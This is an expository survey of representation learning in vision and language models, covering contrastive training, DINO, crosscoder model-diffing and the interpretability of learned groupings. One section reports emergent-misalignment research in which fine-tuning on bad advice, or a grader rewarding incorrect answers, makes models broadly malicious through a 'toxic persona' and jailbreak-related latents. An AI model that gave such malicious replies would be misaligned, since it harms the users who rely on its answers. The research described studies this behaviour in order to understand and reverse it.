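In contrastive learning and self-distillation, choosing how to alter images means deciding which images belong together. For example, two species of flower might have the same shape, but one is yellow (c = 1) and the other violet (c = −1). If the encoder gives each photograph the vector (s, a·c), where s describes the shape and a is how strongly the encoder represents colour, the two species are 2a apart.

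Now suppose the program switches the colour of each copy with probability p. Two copies of one photograph have different colours with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average squared distance between their vectors is

8a²p(1 − p).

If p is 0.5, a copy's colour gives no information about which photograph it came from. Encoding colour only moves partners apart, so the best value of a is zero and the two species share one vector. If p is 0.1, partners still have the same colour 82% of the time. Colour then helps to identify the right partner, so contrastive training can favour keeping some of it. How much recolouring weakens colour categories therefore depends on p.

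Tests on real networks show a similar pattern. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) found that unsupervised networks computed similar vectors for an image before and after the alterations used in training, although the effect was weaker for clustering methods. According to *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020), ignoring colour generally seems to help with broad animal classes but can hurt many flower and bird categories, while ignoring rotation can help with some flowers and hurt animal recognition. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) also found that representations with less colour information did worse at classifying flowers and food.

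Training with strong colour distortion does limited damage to SimCLR's ability to distinguish categories. A linear classifier on its vectors reached 95.0% accuracy on a collection of flowers, against 94.2% for a network trained on ImageNet's labels. On birds it reached 48.4%, against 56.4%. The colour distortion may explain part of that gap, but ImageNet's labels also include many bird species, which gives the supervised network an advantage.

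People can also make the rule more precise. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) replaces arbitrary colour changes with changes based on the physics of light, so an encoder can learn to ignore the colour of the illumination while keeping the colour of the object. This improved results on a range of tasks where an object's colour matters.

*Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that alterations must have some purpose besides teaching an encoder to ignore the altered property. If that were the only goal, researchers could make an encoder ignore hue by converting every image to grey, but they shift the hues at random instead. Common alterations can also change the correct label, for example when brightness indicates the time of day. Another explanation is that random changes make an easy cue unreliable, so the network has to learn harder ones.

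### Easy features that suppress others

SimCLR trains a network to match altered copies of the same image without using labels. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell images apart. They conjecture that a network trained only on crops can use this shortcut to match them without learning much about shape. When they altered images in only one way, networks matched the copies almost perfectly but learned poor representations.

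They then raised the strength of the colour distortion from one eighth to full, which increased SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2% but lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. These results make sense if colour is a shortcut for the contrastive task, since a network that sorted photographs by their overall colours would do badly at predicting class labels anyway. This evidence is indirect, because accuracy doesn't show which features the network used. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found more direct evidence using computer-generated scenes, where an encoder learned the background colour but not the object.

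A system can do better at the contrastive task but worse at classifying images. SimCLR picked the right partner 90.5% of the time at a temperature of 0.05 and 87.8% of the time at 0.1, but its accuracy on ImageNet was lower at 0.05 (59.7% against 64.4%). Better alterations to the images reduce this problem, but the distortion that stops colour from suppressing shape also weakens colour categories.

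### Object outlines in DINO

DINO's best-known result concerns where objects are in a picture. Besides its patch vectors, a vision transformer computes one extra vector that collects information from all the patches. Its attention heads compute how much each patch contributes to that vector. Caron and colleagues took the best head in the last layer, kept the patches that held 60% of the attention, and compared this area with hand-drawn object outlines for the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. They scored the match by Jaccard similarity, the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together.

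DINO scored 45.9%, while the same architecture scored 27.3% when trained on class labels and 22.0% with random weights. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), which re-examines DINO, still presents this as a property that supervised training doesn't produce.

The supervised network may still encode much of the same information elsewhere. In another test, the researchers followed objects through videos by matching patch vectors between frames, without further training. DINO scored 69.9 and a supervised network of the same type scored 66.0. This gap is much smaller than the one in the attention maps, so labels may have more effect on where outlines are easy to find than on whether the network encodes them.

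The nearest-neighbour test is better evidence of categories than an outline, which shows only where something is. The test predicts a new photograph's class from the labels of the 20 most similar training photographs. Using vectors from a small DINO model, it was right 74.5% of the time, almost as often as a linear classifier trained on the same vectors (77.0%). Photographs of the same class therefore lie close together, even though DINO was trained without their labels. But DINO learned from ImageNet, whose photographs people had collected by class.

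### Learning from a child's head camera

Video from a child's head camera is much less tidy. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used 472 hours of recordings from three children aged 6 to 31 months. They trained separate networks on each child's video, then kept the networks fixed and tested them on seven classification tasks and two outlining tasks. They expressed each score as a percentage of that achieved by a DINO model trained on all of ImageNet.

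A DINO model trained on 194 hours of video from one child averaged 69.7%, compared with 18.6% for an untrained network. Training on a random tenth of ImageNet also gave 69.7%, and training on 200 hours of video from adults' head cameras gave 65.6%, so the broad result doesn't seem to depend on anything special about a child's view.

To look for categories, Orhan and Lake computed the average vector of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and plotted the averages on a two-dimensional map. Related classes, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and musical instruments, tended to lie close together. This structure was absent or much weaker in an untrained network. Because the averaging uses labels, the map shows that related classes have similar average vectors, but not that individual photographs fall into separate groups. Searches with single photographs add some support, since the incorrect nearest neighbours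 of an elephant were often dogs, primates or other mammals.

DINO did best of the three embedding methods, which have different objectives, and the masked autoencoder did worst. The tests used fixed vectors with at most one trained layer, so they favour methods that leave categories easy to separate. A masked autoencoder might encode more than these tests show.

Orhan and Lake also trained a next-element model on the video and asked it to complete the lower half of a picture. It usually matched the colour, texture, orientation and rough outline of an object but struggled with fine details, such as a dog's legs. A model trained on all of ImageNet did much better on details. Colour and texture help with this kind of prediction, and the objective does not penalise the model for encoding them.

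### What DINOv2's features respond to

These studies mostly test for categories that people had already labelled. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for others by training a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2's vectors for 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. They required each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real vectors, to make the directions more stable between runs. The autoencoder reproduced over 88% of the variation in the vectors with eight active latents per vector. They then measured how much each latent contributed to linear probes for classification, outlining and depth.

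For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important latents for classification was active almost everywhere except on the animal. When the researchers removed the animal from the picture, this activity vanished, so the latent was not simply detecting background. They call such latents "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a sign that the object is in another part of the image. For outlining, all 50 of the most important latents followed object borders. For depth, the researchers altered images to remove particular cues and found three main families of latents, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and sudden changes in fine detail.

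Hundreds of other latents were active only in the registers, which are extra vectors that don't belong to any patch. These latents responded to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. DINO-style training discourages the network's final output from reflecting blur and colour changes, but traces of similar properties evidently remain in the network. Some other latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, including one pair for white and black shirts.

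The removal test makes the account of "Elsewhere" latents fairly convincing for the classes shown. The names of other latents depend more on how the researchers interpreted example images. The dictionary's assumptions also fit DINOv2 imperfectly. Three latents that indicated position were active across the whole dataset, and many directions were further from perpendicular than the usual theory predicts. Fel and colleagues hypothesize that a concept may be a bounded region around a typical case, such as a rabbit among animals, instead of a single direction.

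### How much one image can teach

Some layers can learn without a large collection of images. In *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) cropped, rotated and recoloured one photograph to make 1,281,167 training images, as many as ImageNet contains. They trained AlexNet on these images with DeepCluster, a method that alternates between clustering the vectors and training the network to predict each image's cluster. They then used linear probes to measure how well each layer separated ImageNet's classes.

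| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, DeepCluster | 18.0% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
| One photograph, DeepCluster | 20.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Random weights | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |

One photograph trained the first two layers about as well as the whole collection did. These layers mostly detect edges and patches of colour, which any busy picture contains. The alterations were essential. In a smaller experiment with another method, training on identical copies of one picture made the first layer barely better than random weights (57.9% against 57.8%), while adding all the alterations raised its score to 68.1%. Good early features are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned categories from its data.

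Asano and colleagues doubted that more unlabelled images would close the gap with supervised training in the deeper layers. Later methods on newer architectures nearly closed it. A small DINO model using fine image patches reached 79.7% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier, compared with 79.8% for a supervised model of similar size.

Recent work tracks how features develop during training, but so far only in models trained with labels. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet's classes and fitted sparse autoencoders to its layers throughout training. After one pass through the data, 70 of the 825 latents they examined responded mainly to a single class, compared with 461 of 1,406 after 300 passes. Features in deeper layers settled sooner, and those that moved usually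 became easier to detect in earlier layers than before.

The late rise in class-specific latents fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the visible content of images shapes a representation before arbitrary labels do. But the class labels may not have caused the rise. A network trained without labels might develop them on a similar schedule, and Järve and colleagues leave self-supervised training to future work.

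### Photographs that already centre on objects

Cropping also relies on how people take photographs. If a heron fills most of a picture, two random crops will probably both show part of it, and training will give different parts of the bird similar representations. In a street scene, one crop might show a heron and the other a truck, and training would then make the representations of those two objects more similar. Lao's comparison of DINO models, in which object-centred data raised ImageNet accuracy, fits this explanation.

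Centred photographs alone aren't enough to teach a network to separate objects from backgrounds, however. The networks trained on a child's video attended more to backgrounds than the network trained on all of ImageNet, but so did networks trained on small random parts of ImageNet, whose photographs are just as centred. Orhan and Lake suggest that learning this separation may require images of objects against many different backgrounds.

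The subject of the photographs also affects what a network learns. When Caron and colleagues trained the same DINO architecture on 1.2 million pictures of landmarks instead of ImageNet, its score for retrieving photographs of the same Oxford landmark rose from 41.8 to 51.5. The training used no landmark labels, but people had chosen to collect pictures of landmarks. Even the head-camera video was partly selected, since the children chose where to go and what to look at.

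## What feedback changes in a trained language model

Language models also form most of their categories without labels. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then adjust it with demonstrations, preferences and checkable answers. This second phase changes behaviour a great deal. A base model continues whatever text it receives, while the chat model made from it answers questions and refuses some requests. How much the second phase changes the model's concepts is less clear. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, point out that researchers have long suspected that such tuning mostly redirects existing abilities but lack conclusive evidence.

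### What each signal specifies

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that people wrote for other purposes. It provides the correct next word at every position but doesn't mark any text as a good answer, so a satirical column full of bad advice counts as much per word as a medical textbook.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations applies the same loss as pretraining to example conversations, usually computed only on the words of the answer. Each demonstration gives one acceptable answer word for word, including its tone and method, but doesn't show which of these details matter.

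With preferences, a person or another model picks the better of two answers. Developers often train a separate reward model to give each answer a score r by minimising

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores. The comparison doesn't say why one answer is better, so the reward model has to guess from many examples.

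When a program can check the answers, it tests only the result, such as the final number in a calculation. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training raises or lowers the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward minus the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of four answers is right, the difference is 0.75 for that answer and −0.25 for each of the others. If all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training therefore depends heavily on what the model can already do.

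### Four things that can happen to a concept

Feedback could create a concept, delete one, make one stronger or weaker, or connect one to different behaviour. Different observations would support each of these:

| Effect | In the base model | In the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Created | no probe or latent finds it | a probe or latent finds it |
| Deleted | a probe or latent finds it | no probe or latent finds it |
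| Stronger or weaker | active on certain inputs | same direction and inputs, but a different activation |
| Connected to different behaviour | changing it has one effect on the output | changing it has another effect |

The first two rows depend on a failed search, which is weak evidence because a better probe might succeed. The third is easy to confuse with a change in which inputs activate the concept. Suppose a refusal latent's average activation rises from 0.2 before tuning to 0.6 afterwards. The latent might activate three times as strongly on the same prompts, or as strongly as before on three times as many prompts. Only the last row requires an intervention, because a model can encode a concept exactly as before but use it differently.

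### One dictionary for two models

A simple way to compare two models is to train a sparse autoencoder on one and apply it to the other. This worked surprisingly well in 2024 on Mistral 7B, an open language model. When researchers replaced the chat model's middle-layer vectors with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on the base model, the chat model's next-word loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80, compared with 1.78 for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The base model's autoencoder reproduced 60.9% of the variation in the vectors, and the chat model's reproduced 69.2%. The test left out a small number of extremely large vectors that neither autoencoder transferred to. The method also failed on an early 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, whose weights had changed more than usual during chat tuning.

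A borrowed dictionary can show that old directions still work, but it has no entries for new ones. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced an alternative, the crosscoder. It reads both models' vectors for the same piece of text, h_base and h_chat, and computes one shared list of activations z. Each latent j then has two decoder directions, one for rebuilding each model's vector:

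ĥ_base = Σⱼ zⱼ d_base,j and ĥ_chat = Σⱼ zⱼ d_chat,j,

plus a constant offset for each model. The loss is

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖).

If a latent is no use for rebuilding the base model's vectors, the penalty should shrink its base direction to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

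Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its Δ is from 0.9 to 1, shared if it is from 0.4 to 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. Suppose a latent for harmful requests has a chat direction of length 1. If its base direction has length 0.05, Δ is 0.975 and the latent is chat-only. If the base direction has length 0.9, Δ is 0.55 and the latent is shared. If the length is 0.5, Δ is 0.75, and the latent belongs to none of these groups.

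Lindsey and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a dictionary of one million latents. Between 4,000 and 5,000 latents were specific to each version. Nearly all the shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions had little or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. They called the work preliminary and found most of the model-specific latents hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later confirmed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that model-specific latents tend to be active very often and respond to several unrelated things.

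### Why shared latents looked new

Minder and colleagues traced part of the problem to the penalty, which can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways.

In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak direction that belongs there. Suppose a latent has activation 1, and the concept has strength 1 in the chat model's vector but only 0.1 in the base model's. With λ = 0.2, the crosscoder chooses the length b of the base direction to minimise

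(0.1 − b)² + 0.2b = 0.01 + b².

The best choice is b = 0. The latent then has Δ = 1 and looks new, although the base model already had the concept.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. If the concept has activation 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model, one shared latent has a penalty of λ × 3 × (1 + 1) = 6λ, and two separate latents have a total penalty of 3λ + 3λ = 6λ. Both solutions also reconstruct the vectors equally well, so the loss does not favour the one that correctly represents the concept as shared.

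Minder and colleagues detect both errors by finding the multiple β of the latent's chat direction that best rebuilds each model's vectors. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has, and near 1 for one that both have. In a simple case, β is the concept's strength times the share of the latent's active inputs on which the concept is present. If 100 inputs activate the latent, and the concept has strength 2 in both models but is present on all 100 inputs in the chat model and on 90 in the base model, then β is 2 for the chat model and 1.8 for the base model. The ratio ν is then 0.9, so the latent isn't new to the chat model. To tell which error occurred, they compute the ratio separately for the part of the vector that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part it misses.

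The correction is to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents are active and doesn't penalise the lengths of their directions. Representing a concept with a pair of twin latents then uses up two of the allowed active latents instead of one, so training favours a single shared latent.

### How many latents are new after tuning

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The table shows how many latents had a Δ of at least 0.9, and how many of those also had a ν above 0.6. A ν above 0.6 suggests that the latent was not new.

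| Tuned model | Original penalty: looked new | Of these, false | BatchTopK: looked new | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

In the Gemma chat comparison, the 134 latents make up about 0.2% of the dictionary's 73,728. Deletion looks even rarer, since the number of base-only latents fell from 1,437 to 5. The correction didn't simply hide the new latents, because among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in each crosscoder, 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder had both ratios below 0.2, the strictest threshold in the comparison, compared with 13 in the other crosscoder.

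BatchTopK has its own bias, however, toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so BatchTopK favors it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried a version without this bias. It produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones mostly came from decoupling.

Many of the surviving latents have clear meanings. One responds when a user states something false, and several respond to different reasons for refusing. Another responds more strongly when a user asks the model "When were you scared?" (an activation of 57) than when the user asks when people are scared (16). The refusal latents also affect behaviour. Strengthening one made the model say it could not give instructions for making cheese, though it then described the process anyway. About 40% of the chat-only latents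 respond mainly to the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Ordinary text rarely contains these markers, so the base model probably represented little about them.

The researchers also tested how much of the change in behaviour the latents explain. They added selected latents to the base model's vectors, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the difference from the chat model's normal predictions. Over the first nine tokens (words or pieces of words) they scored, the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ removed 50% of this difference, the other half removed 6%, and the whole dictionary removed 78%. Over full responses, the whole dictionary removed 59%, and the part of the vectors that it did not reconstruct removed slightly more. Much of what chat tuning changed is therefore outside the dictionary, so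 a count of new latents can't include it.

The original penalty produced 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. Where they are almost never active together, both models seem to encode the same concept in the same way but apply it to different text.

### Demonstrations and rewards on the same problems

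The table's comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't include a matching model trained on demonstrations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) included one in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, where they trained two versions of the same base model on the same math problems. One version imitated full solutions written by a stronger model, and the other received rewards for correct final answers.

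Training Qwen2.5-7B on demonstrations and training it on rewards both improved its mathematics, but demonstrations did more damage to its other abilities. Its score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after training on demonstrations and only to 76.1% after training on rewards. In crosscoders trained on the base model and each tuned version, most latents were shared. Training on demonstrations added many latents that were almost entirely specific to the tuned model and removed a noticeable number of the base model's latents, while training on rewards did little of either. A single crosscoder trained on all three models showed the same contrast.

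Shi and colleagues used the same penalty that gave misleading results in earlier crosscoders, so their counts of new latents are probably too high. The difference between the counts for demonstrations and rewards is more credible because the same method produced both, although shrinkage could exaggerate it if demonstrations weaken more of the old concepts. The difference also makes sense because a worked solution prescribes a particular wording and method, while a reward lets the model use its own.

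They then looked for latents behind the wider improvement. For each of five general tests, they collected questions that the base model got wrong and the rewarded model got right, and kept the latents that were much more active in the rewarded model. Fifty latents met this criterion on all five tests for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these latents to zero made the rewarded models fail 14–46% of these questions. Raising them in the base models made those models correctly answer 12.5–56% of questions they had missed.

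Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model had the knowledge but lacked a signal to use it. The second result supports this less strongly than it appears to. The test set included only questions the base model had answered wrong, so a disturbance that made it choose at random among four options would raise its score from zero to about 25%, and several of the gains are not far above that. However, the two interventions had consistent effects on two tests that the researchers had not used to choose the latents, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

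*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) attributes a model's ability to use software tools to one feature, which may be something specific that reinforcement learning added. One of the paper's two crosscoder designs reserves some latents for each model in advance (819 of 8,192 in one dictionary), so a few will be specific to the rewarded model whatever training did. The crosscoder also affects the behaviour it is supposed to explain. When its reconstructions replaced the rewarded model's own vectors, correct tool use rose from 19% to 50.1%. The result may locate the skill without showing that rewards created a new concept.

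### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

The best-known evidence that feedback works through concepts a model already has is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure computer code, can give malicious replies to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of bad advice in any one of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance.

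To find out what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on text from the model's pretraining. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. Then they added each latent's direction to the original model's activation vectors, to see whether this alone caused misbehaviour, and subtracted it from those of the misaligned models. Among the ten latents with the strongest effects, the strongest was one they named "toxic persona". It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents and to requests that the model play such a character. Most of the other nine respond to sarcasm, satire or fiction.

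Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches the model many kinds of character. Strengthening a bad character lowers the loss by making the bad advice in the training examples more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to say other bad things. Their reinforcement learning experiment supports this. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using another model to grade its answers. When the grader favoured incorrect answers, o3-mini also became broadly misaligned, although nobody had shown it any malicious text to imitate. A single score per answer carries so little information that the training probably selected a character the model already had.

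The change was also easy to reverse. Thirty-five training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

The experiment shows that strengthening an old concept is enough to cause the behaviour and that weakening it suppresses much of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning changed nothing else. The dictionary was trained on pretraining text, so it has entries only for directions that help to rebuild vectors from such text. If fine-tuning had created a new direction, the dictionary would have missed it or represented it as a mixture of old ones.

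In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, to exclude changes caused by the field itself. Between 7% and 27% of latents shifted. Latents for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation rose, while those for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant fell. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single jailbreak latent made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned. Strengthening latents drawn at random from the same list almost never had this effect. The size of a latent's shift didn't predict how strongly it affected behaviour, so a rise in activation alone is poor evidence that a concept is responsible for the behaviour.

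Vetter and colleagues also searched one million web documents for those that most activated the harmful latents, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. This suggests that strengthening the concept is not enough and that training also has to connect it to the way the model answers users, although the style of the machine-written text could instead explain the difference.

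### Whether feedback only redirects concepts

In these experiments, the redirection of existing latents explains most of the measured changes better than the formation of new ones. Chat tuning left nearly all latents in place, rewards added few or none, and persona latents that were already present were enough to reverse a model's behaviour.

The chat-only latents are the main evidence that tuning creates new concepts, but it is unclear how many of them are new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has become active on different inputs. The latent for questions about the model's own feelings might be new, or it might combine older concepts of fear, questions and being addressed. One could test this directly by training a linear probe on the base model's vectors to predict when that latent is active in the chat model. If the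 probe were accurate and highly selective, the distinction was probably there before tuning. The many new latents that Shi and colleagues found after training on demonstrations need the same test.

Light training could explain much of the pattern without any general rule about feedback. A few thousand examples can't change a large network very much, and Wang and colleagues say they expected representations to stay similar after such brief fine-tuning. They suggest that longer training may require crosscoders instead of ordinary dictionaries. The failed transfer on the early Gemma model also supports this explanation, since the dictionary stopped working where the weights had changed most. The Qwen model in the reinforcement-learning comparison showed no new latents even after extended training with rewards. But it has only 1.5 billion parameters, and it had already learned to reason from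 demonstrations before the reward training, so the comparison doesn't measure what that earlier stage added.

Rewards can create concepts in a system that has none to redirect, as AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts show. A language model trained on rewards for long enough might form new concepts too, especially on problems where its pretrained ones rarely produce a right answer. It would still need to succeed occasionally, because it learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

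## Whether self-supervised representations are easier to read

Class labels might make a network's features easier for people to understand, because they name categories that people already use. But labels also push a network to drop differences that people can see, such as those between two breeds when both are labeled "dog". And DINO's clear object outlines appeared in a network trained without labels.

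"Readable" can mean at least three things. Suppose a network groups together photographs of herons standing in water. A person might learn to recognise an eleventh example after seeing ten, name the group "wading birds", or use that name to predict where in a new photograph the matching feature will be active, and how strongly. Someone can recognise a style of photograph without a word for it, and a name such as "bird" can fit every example but lead to poor predictions.

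Networks trained on class labels do better on tests of naming, partly because the tests use similar labels. A self-supervised encoder had a modest advantage in one recent test of prediction. In the main study of learning, people could learn many groupings that formed without labels, but the study did not test a supervised network's groupings.

### Learning a grouping from examples

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) measured how well people recruited online could learn a network's groupings. Each person saw ten photographs from one group, then chose which of two more belonged to it. Guessing would be right half the time.

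The groups came from two self-supervised methods trained on ImageNet. SeLa sorts images into 3,000 groups as part of its training. MoCo, a contrastive method, produces only vectors, so the researchers divided these into 3,000 clusters with k-means. To compare a group with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they computed its purity,

Π = 1 − H / log 1,000,

where H is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the group. Purity is 1 if all the images have the same label and 0 if they are spread evenly over all 1,000. It is not the share of images with the commonest label. An even spread over m labels has an entropy of log m, so a purity of 0.5 is as mixed as an even spread over about 32 labels, and a purity of 0.4 is as mixed as an even spread over 63.

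In the main test, the wrong photograph came from anywhere outside the group. In a harder version, it came from the other group with the closest average vector. The table gives people's accuracy for SeLa first and MoCo second. For the last column, people read a description of the group instead of seeing examples.

| Purity | As mixed as an even spread over | Random wrong photograph | Wrong photograph from the most similar group | Description instead of examples |
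|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 63–126 labels | 71.8%, 89.8% | 55.3%, 56.8% | 84.2%, 78.3% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 32–63 labels | 94.2%, 93.8% | 60.0%, 63.2% | 95.3%, 95.0% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8–16 labels | 99.7%, 98.8% | 63.2%, 64.7% | 97.0%, 96.3% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1–2 labels | 98.8%, 99.2% | 72.2%, 74.8% | 98.8%, 98.5% |
| ImageNet classes | 1 label | 99.0% | not tested | 95.6% |

People therefore learned some very mixed groups almost as well as ImageNet's own classes. A group can include photographs with dozens of different labels and still have an obvious theme, because ImageNet's labels are only one way to sort its photographs. But the task is easy when the wrong photograph is picked at random. If the ten examples all show water birds, the wrong photograph might show a guitar, and a rough idea of the theme is enough to reject it.

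Accuracy of 55–75% against the most similar group shows that people often couldn't tell similar groups apart. Laina and colleagues suggest that 3,000 groups are too many, so the methods split categories that should stay whole. Some of the splits still make sense to people. One pair of SeLa groups separates portraits of snow leopards from full-body pictures, and another separates indoor volleyball from beach volleyball, a distinction that ImageNet's labels don't make.

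The harder test has no baseline, and people might also struggle to separate two similar ImageNet classes, such as two kinds of terrier, after seeing ten examples of one. The researchers also chose ten groups from each range of purity, so the averages don't show how readable a typical group is. The study is good evidence that training without labels can produce groupings people can learn. But it can't show whether training with labels would produce better ones, because it compared them with classes people had defined, not with groups found in a supervised network's vectors.

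### Describing a grouping in words

The description test used the same choice between two photographs, so its results can be compared with those from examples. Descriptions worked slightly less well than examples for most groups, but better for the least pure SeLa groups (84.2% against 71.8%). Many of these groups contain blurred or grainy pictures of unrelated things, and a phrase like "low quality photo" conveys the common property faster than ten examples.

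Laina and colleagues also generated descriptions automatically. An existing captioning model described every photograph, and for each group a program picked the caption closest in meaning to the group's other captions and furthest from those of other groups. With these descriptions, people were right 93.3% of the time for SeLa groups with a purity of 0.4–0.5, compared with 95.3% with human-written descriptions. A network trained without labels can therefore be described without anyone writing a description, although the captioning model learned from captioned images.

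The names of ImageNet classes gave 95.6% accuracy, about the same as descriptions of groups that mix dozens of labels. The groups could still be less clearly defined than the classes, because class names can be unfamiliar, and a description that fits only part of a mixed group may be enough to reject a random photograph.

### Naming single units

An older method uses existing human-drawn labels to name individual units. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, combined several image collections into one with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept.

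The method treats each unit as a detector and looks for the concept it detects best. In the convolutional networks they tested, a unit has an activation at every location in an image. Zhou and colleagues marked the locations where a unit's activation was among its highest 0.5% over the whole collection, and enlarged this map to the size of the picture. They then compared the marked area M with the area L that people had labelled as concept c, and added up the results over all images:

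IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|.

IoU (intersection over union) is the same measure as the Jaccard similarity used for DINO's outlines. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten dog detectors count once.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If the marked and labelled areas are the same size, they only have to share about 8% of their area to pass. But a strict threshold would penalize units that detect large concepts. If sky covered 10% of the images, a unit active on 0.5% of the area could score at most 0.05, even if it was active only on sky. Zhou and colleagues report that changing the threshold affected the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

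They used this score to compare AlexNets trained in different ways. Training on Places365, which has 1.6 million photographs labelled with 365 kinds of scene, produced the largest number of distinct detectors. Many of these responded to objects, although the labels named only scenes, presumably because recognising a bed helps a network recognise a bedroom. The twelve self-supervised networks, all but one of which used AlexNet or a close variant, had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the self-supervised tasks of the time were much worse than labels at producing interpretable concepts.

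The self-supervised task also affected which detectors appeared. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs had no colour. One trained to predict the sound that goes with a video frame had some detectors for objects and parts, which may help identify the source of the sound. In a separate test, a ResNet-18 trained to write captions developed many object detectors, so supervision other than class labels can also produce them.

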